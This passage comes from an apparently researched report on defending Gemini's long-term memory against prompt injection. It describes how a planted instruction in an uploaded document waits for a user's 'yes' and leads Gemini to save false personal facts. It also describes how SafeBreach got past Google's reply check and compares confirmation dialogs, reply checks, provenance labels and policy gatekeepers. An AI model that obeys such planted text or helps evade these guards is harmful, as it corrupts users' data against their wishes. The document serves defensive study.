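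The saves may also have taken a route that doesn't involve a tool call. In some assistants, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this design with a program that received the user's message and the assistant's reply but not the document. It could save a false fact only if the assistant had repeated it in its reply, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro this still happened in 54.2 percent of the cases about preferences and beliefs. Gemini's newer store, Memory, also gathers facts from past chats without the user asking. If it works similarly, a rule that withholds tools wouldn't protect it for even one turn, and a planted sentence in a summary would be enough to get a false fact saved.

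## Guards that act when the memory is about to be written

A planted instruction has to cause a save before it can corrupt Gemini's saved information. A write-time guard acts at that moment, so it doesn't matter how many turns the instruction has waited. In one respect, the guard's task is harder than that of a filter that looks for hostile text in a document. The guard has only a short, harmless-looking sentence, such as the user's age, and has to determine whether the user wants Gemini to save it.

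### Telling the user or asking first

Gemini already had the lightest guard in 2024, a notice after each save with a link to the list of saved information. The notice checks nothing and adds one line to an honest user's screen, but a false entry stays if the user does nothing.

Rehberger recommended in Embrace The Red that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before saving a new memory. This reverses the default, because a user who ignores the question ends up with no entry. In the earlier example with invented numbers, Gemini tried to save false facts for 7.5 victims a year, and about five of them missed the notice. If 30 percent of the 7.5 approved the confirmation dialog without reading it, about two would end up with a false memory.

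The dialog has to show the exact sentence to be saved. If it asks only whether to save "this", a user who wanted to hear more about Einstein could take it to mean the Einstein material. A dialog saying that the user is 102 years old is hard to misread. Google already does something similar for calendars. In its June 2025 example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found before asking for approval.

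The approval should also cover only what the dialog showed. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a single-use approval tied to the tool, the value and the time, and void if the value changes afterwards. Gemini would need something like this for memory because it can reword what it stores, as Ellis found when a fact typed in Afrikaans appeared in English.

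Nassi and colleagues suggested a softer version, a countdown with a cancel button, along with a button to undo the action afterwards. They left the countdown out of their estimate of how much defences would help, because it relies on the user to stop the attack. As with the notice, the false entry is still saved if the user isn't paying attention.

Even an exact dialog works only if people read it, and people who see many dialogs stop reading them. Lidzborski, the Google engineer, said in his March 2026 talk that users start by checking and then "just become approval bots", according to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, call this prompt fatigue and would reserve explicit confirmations for riskier actions.

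### Checking that the reply fits the question

Software can instead apply part of the consent argument as a rule by checking whether the user's reply makes sense as permission. It compares the user's message with Gemini's last message and allows the tool call only if the two together amount to a request for it. "Remember that I'm vegetarian" passes regardless of what Gemini last wrote. "Yes" passes if Gemini has just offered to remember something, but it should fail if Gemini has just offered to say more about Einstein.

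Users rarely notice such a check. It sometimes rejects a vague but honest reply, such as "do that too", and the user then has to say what they meant.

An attacker can write some of the evidence a guard relies on. In Rehberger's attack, Gemini's last message contained the planted instruction as well as a closing question. A guard that considered only the question would refuse the save, but one that accepted any link between the user's reply and the tool call might allow it.

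### Asking about every sensitive call after a document

Rehberger also proposed that Gemini ask the user to confirm every sensitive tool call once untrusted content has entered the context. This is the wider rule from the previous section, except that Gemini asks the user instead of refusing the call. It would protect mailboxes and calendars as well as memory.

It also produces many confirmation dialogs, many of them unrelated to the document. A user who has a report summarized and mentions a peanut allergy five turns later has to confirm that the allergy should be saved.

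*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, describes a way to ask the user for approval less often. The user can endorse a piece of untrusted content once, and the agent then treats it as trusted. In the paper's example, a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a sensitive tool, so one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

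That works for an email the user has read, but it would be a poor fit for a document the user wants summarized and hasn't read. A user who saw that the document was about Einstein might well endorse it, and would then have approved the planted instruction before it triggered any action.

### Tracking where each value came from

The fifth guard depends on the origin of the data. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along when a model makes something new from it. The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If a model produces z from x and y, then

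label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ picks the less trusted of the two, so T ⊔ U = U. A summary of a stranger's document is untrusted even though Gemini wrote the summary. This matters for Rehberger's attack because the planted instruction keeps its label when Gemini copies it into its own reply.

Researchers at Google DeepMind applied this idea to AI assistants in a 2025 system called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, without seeing any untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return a piece of data such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the plan, labels the data and checks each tool call against a policy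 before making it.

Suppose the plan is to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him a message. Anybody in the chat could have planted a false address, though they couldn't have added a step to the plan. The address is therefore untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the message.

CaMeL would work well against the first turn of Rehberger's attack. Its plan would be to read the document, have the quarantined model summarize it, and show the result. The planted instruction would reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools, and would end up as text in the summary.

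The second turn is harder because the privileged model can't interpret "yes" without Gemini's last message, which now contains the attacker's text. The model could leave the message unread and ask the user what "yes" refers to, or it could read the message and lose its isolation. FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets a planning model read such text, but then treats everything in the planner's context as untrusted, which restricts what the planner may do next. A FIDES-like Gemini could therefore read the summary, work out that "yes" referred to Einstein and continue the conversation, but it could not save a memory without asking the user.

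The policy for a save can be written as a condition on two labels:

label(decision) = T and label(fact) = T.

The first label belongs to the context in which the model decided to save, and the second to the sentence it would store. In Rehberger's attack both are U, so either half of the condition alone would stop the save. A developer can also drop the second half, which lets users ask Gemini to remember facts from documents. The attack still fails, because the decision to save came from the document.

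These systems have a reputation for making agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, in which such defences cut the share of completed tasks by up to 30 percent. They consider the comparison unfair, because the protected agents had to finish without any human help, while the unprotected ones would in practice stop and ask for approval. When they counted approvals, even a basic form of label tracking reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, which knows the policies and plans around them, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9. At least on this benchmark, label tracking interrupts users less than asking about every sensitive call.

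Rehberger's attack used a file that the user uploaded. Tallam and Miller recommend a separate label for data from such files, since a system could otherwise treat whatever the user supplies as if the user had written it.

### Labels that survive the save

A label on a chat does little good if the saved sentence loses it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when an assistant condenses a web page into a short note worded as if it recorded the user's own habits. The attacker's instruction survives, but nothing in the note shows that it came from someone other than the user.

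Xu and colleagues had language models write such notes, then gave an agent a task that could lead it to act on them. With notes written by the mid-sized model Qwen2.5-14B, the attacker's action went through in 93 percent of the synthetic cases. In another set of cases, a content filter still let 52 percent through because little in the rewritten notes looked hostile. Their defence has the platform record each memory's source separately from its text and check that record before any risky action. It blocked every unauthorized action when the records were correct.

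Louck found a similar result with a different system. A computer check of a small formal model of an agent's memory showed that an attacker can get past any defence that judges a memory by its wording, or by a record of its history that rewriting can break. A label fixed to the memory's true source at the time of writing prevented this. In tests on eight language models, attacks of this kind succeeded up to 68 percent of the time against existing defences and never against Louck's system. Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, so someone else needs to confirm that result.

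Neither system protects very well against Rehberger's false facts, because both mainly restrict what an agent does with a memory, and telling users their age is not a risky action. Xu and colleagues let an agent read and look things up based on external memories, and Louck accepts that untrusted memories may still appear in answers, with their source shown. Under Louck's system, a user who asked about their age might be told that they are 102 and that the figure came from a document. That is an improvement, because the user would know where to look.

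Xu and colleagues also exclude attacks that trick a real user into a real confirmation, which they leave to the design of confirmation screens. This exclusion matters for delayed tool invocation because if a platform recorded a typed "yes" as the user's confirmation, it would label the attacker's facts as having the user's authority, and that label would protect the false memory.

Choosing how finely to label memories is also difficult. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for AI agents, warns that one label for a whole session would make most of the agent's memory unusable, so it labels each entry. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a November survey, says that treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted is safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work. It adds that current defences check memories when an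 agent writes them but don't reassess them later, and it recommends expiry dates, version histories and rollback. With a source label on each entry, a user who learned that a document was malicious could delete everything that came from it.

Labels also seem the best fit for Gemini's newer store, Memory. A dialog for every detail would defeat the purpose of a feature that works without being asked. Google could instead let Memory learn only from words the user typed, which would keep out a false fact that Gemini had repeated in a summary.

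### The attack and an honest request

Another user might upload a lease, get a summary and type "remember when it ends". This user wants Gemini to store something from a document, so a refusal or an extra question is a false alarm. Nobody has run this comparison on Gemini, so the entries below are inferred from how each guard works.

| Guard | Einstein document, user types "yes" | Lease, user types "remember when it ends" |
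|---|---|---|
| Notice after the save | Gemini saves the false facts and then tells the user | Gemini saves the date and then tells the user |
| Confirmation naming the memory | Gemini asks, and the attack fails if the user reads the sentence | Gemini asks, which costs the user a click |
| Check that the reply fits the question | Gemini refuses if only the closing question counts, but may save if the planted instruction counts too | Gemini saves the date |
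| Confirmation of every sensitive call after untrusted content | Gemini asks, and the attack fails if the dialog names the facts and the user reads them | Gemini asks, as it would for any other save in this chat |
| Tracking where values came from | Gemini refuses or asks, because the decision and the facts both came from the document | Gemini saves the date if only the decision must be trusted, and otherwise refuses or asks |

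A strict reply check and label tracking that requires only a trusted decision both handle the two cases correctly without interrupting the user. Neither would detect a false end date that somebody had put in the lease. A confirmation would display the false date, but the user would have to open the lease and perhaps call the landlord to find the error. By the consent argument, the user has authorized that save, so a guard against unauthorized saves need not stop it.

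If the user had typed the date into the message, even the strict form of label tracking would have let it through, because the date would have come from the user. Rehberger's proposal would still require a dialog because the lease is in the context.

False alarms also make the dialogs less effective. Suppose that each of the million users in the earlier example saves two facts from documents in a year. If Gemini asks users to confirm every save, it shows two million dialogs for legitimate saves and 7.5 that an attacker caused, or about one in 270,000. Because approving is almost always the right choice, users will learn to approve every time. If Gemini asked only when the decision to save came from untrusted text, users would seldom see the dialog for legitimate saves and would be more likely to stop and read it.

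### Plan, validate, execute

Lidzborski's design combines several of these guards. According to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, the agent first lists the actions it plans to take. A gatekeeper in the surrounding software checks each action against a policy and what the user wants, and either blocks a mismatch or asks the user. The agent takes an action only after it passes this check, and the software can still stop execution if something goes wrong.

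In Rehberger's attack, the plan would be to save several personal facts. This matches neither the request for a summary nor the offer about Einstein, so the gatekeeper should block it or ask the user.

The software also records how risky the context has become and restricts tools accordingly. For example, it can block requests to outside websites after Gemini has opened the user's Workspace data. The record can last across turns, whereas Google's rule covered only one turn.

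The design's weak point is how the gatekeeper determines what the user wants. If the gatekeeper is a language model reading the conversation, the attacker's text can target it too. Lidzborski warned in the same talk that a second model acting as a judge can be fooled by the same tricks as the first, and argued for enforcement in program code. The talk's companion page, *Surviving the Perfect Storm* (2026), points to Conseca, a framework that generates a policy for each task that a person can check. A policy written for "summarize this document" before Gemini had opened the document would not permit saving memories. A policy for "yes" is harder to write, for the same reason that CaMeL's planner doesn't handle it well.

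It is unclear how much of this Google uses. The talk's abstract, in Thinkst's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026), presents the design as the strategy that protects Gemini and Workspace. Gavish writes that a central policy engine governs user confirmations and the rules on chaining tools. Neither source includes the policy for the memory tool.

### Gemini after Google's 2025 changes

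In a statement on the website for Nassi, Cohen and Yair's study, Google said that Gemini now needed explicit approval for potentially risky operations that involve Workspace data, cross from one application to another or control devices. Google also reran the team's attacks, with many variations, to check that the defences worked. The statement doesn't mention saved information, though a broad reading of "risky operations" might include it.

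Or Yair tested Gemini's voice assistant again and published the results for SafeBreach on 3 June 2026. Yair planted a plain delayed instruction to open a window when the user said "yes" or "thanks", much like those that had worked in the earlier study. Gemini refused every time, but it opened the window when the user asked directly or agreed after Gemini had asked about the window.

Yair inferred from Gemini's behaviour that Google was probably comparing the user's last message with Gemini's last output, which is the reply check described above. Yair doesn't say how many attempts there were, but the change from regular success to constant refusal is good evidence that Google had blocked the simple form of delayed tool invocation, at least for home devices.

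SafeBreach soon bypassed the reply check by getting a user to say "yes" without knowing what they were approving, and Gemini saved a false name to its long-term memory. SafeBreach also got Gemini to schedule a daily task that would read the user's recent messages.

SafeBreach reported this to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. The classifier is a reading-time guard, which tries to catch the attacker's text on arrival. Google may also have changed the reply check, but SafeBreach doesn't report that it did. If the check is unchanged, an attacker whose text got past the classifier could still satisfy it.

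In their 2025 study, Nassi and colleagues recommended a combination of defences, including a ban on updating saved information after Gemini had used a tool that brings in outside data. They estimated that an attacker would then need advanced expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. SafeBreach's result also casts doubt on this forecast, because it reported a saved memory seven weeks after Google's statement, using ordinary messages to a phone. But the forecast may still be right about the full combination, since Google probably had not adopted the ban. A working version would have blocked a save that followed the reading of notifications.

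### Why the calendar attacks never reached memory

In their 2025 study, Nassi and colleagues never got delayed instructions to save a memory, though Rehberger had done so a few months earlier. The difference has several possible explanations.

Google might have tightened the memory tool between Rehberger's report in December 2024 and the team's in February 2025. Rehberger promised to amend his post if Google fixed the problem. He hasn't amended it, but Google may not have told him about a fix.

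The accounts may also have differed. A team testing a free account before February 2025 would have had no memory tool to attack, and Yair doesn't say what kind of account the team used.

The delivery method seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because SafeBreach later got a memory saved through phone notifications. Gemini fetches notifications with a tool, as it does invitations and emails.

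The trigger words may explain why Rehberger's attack on memory worked and the team's attempts failed. Many of the team's published attacks waited for "thanks", which doesn't agree to anything, while Rehberger's user typed "yes" after a message that mentioned a save. If Google was already checking the user's reply before saving to memory, and the check considered the whole of Gemini's last message, it would have accepted "yes" and rejected "thanks". This would also fit the later attack, in which the check could match the user's "yes" to a save. But some of the team's triggers included "sure", and Yair doesn't list the words used in the failed attempts on memory.

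In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues got immediate saves from the live Gemini website, which is evidence against a reply check on every save. Either the check didn't apply to memory on the website, or those saves bypassed it. Testing Rehberger's document on one account, first with "yes" as the trigger and then with "thanks", would show whether the user's reply makes a difference, but nobody has published such a test.
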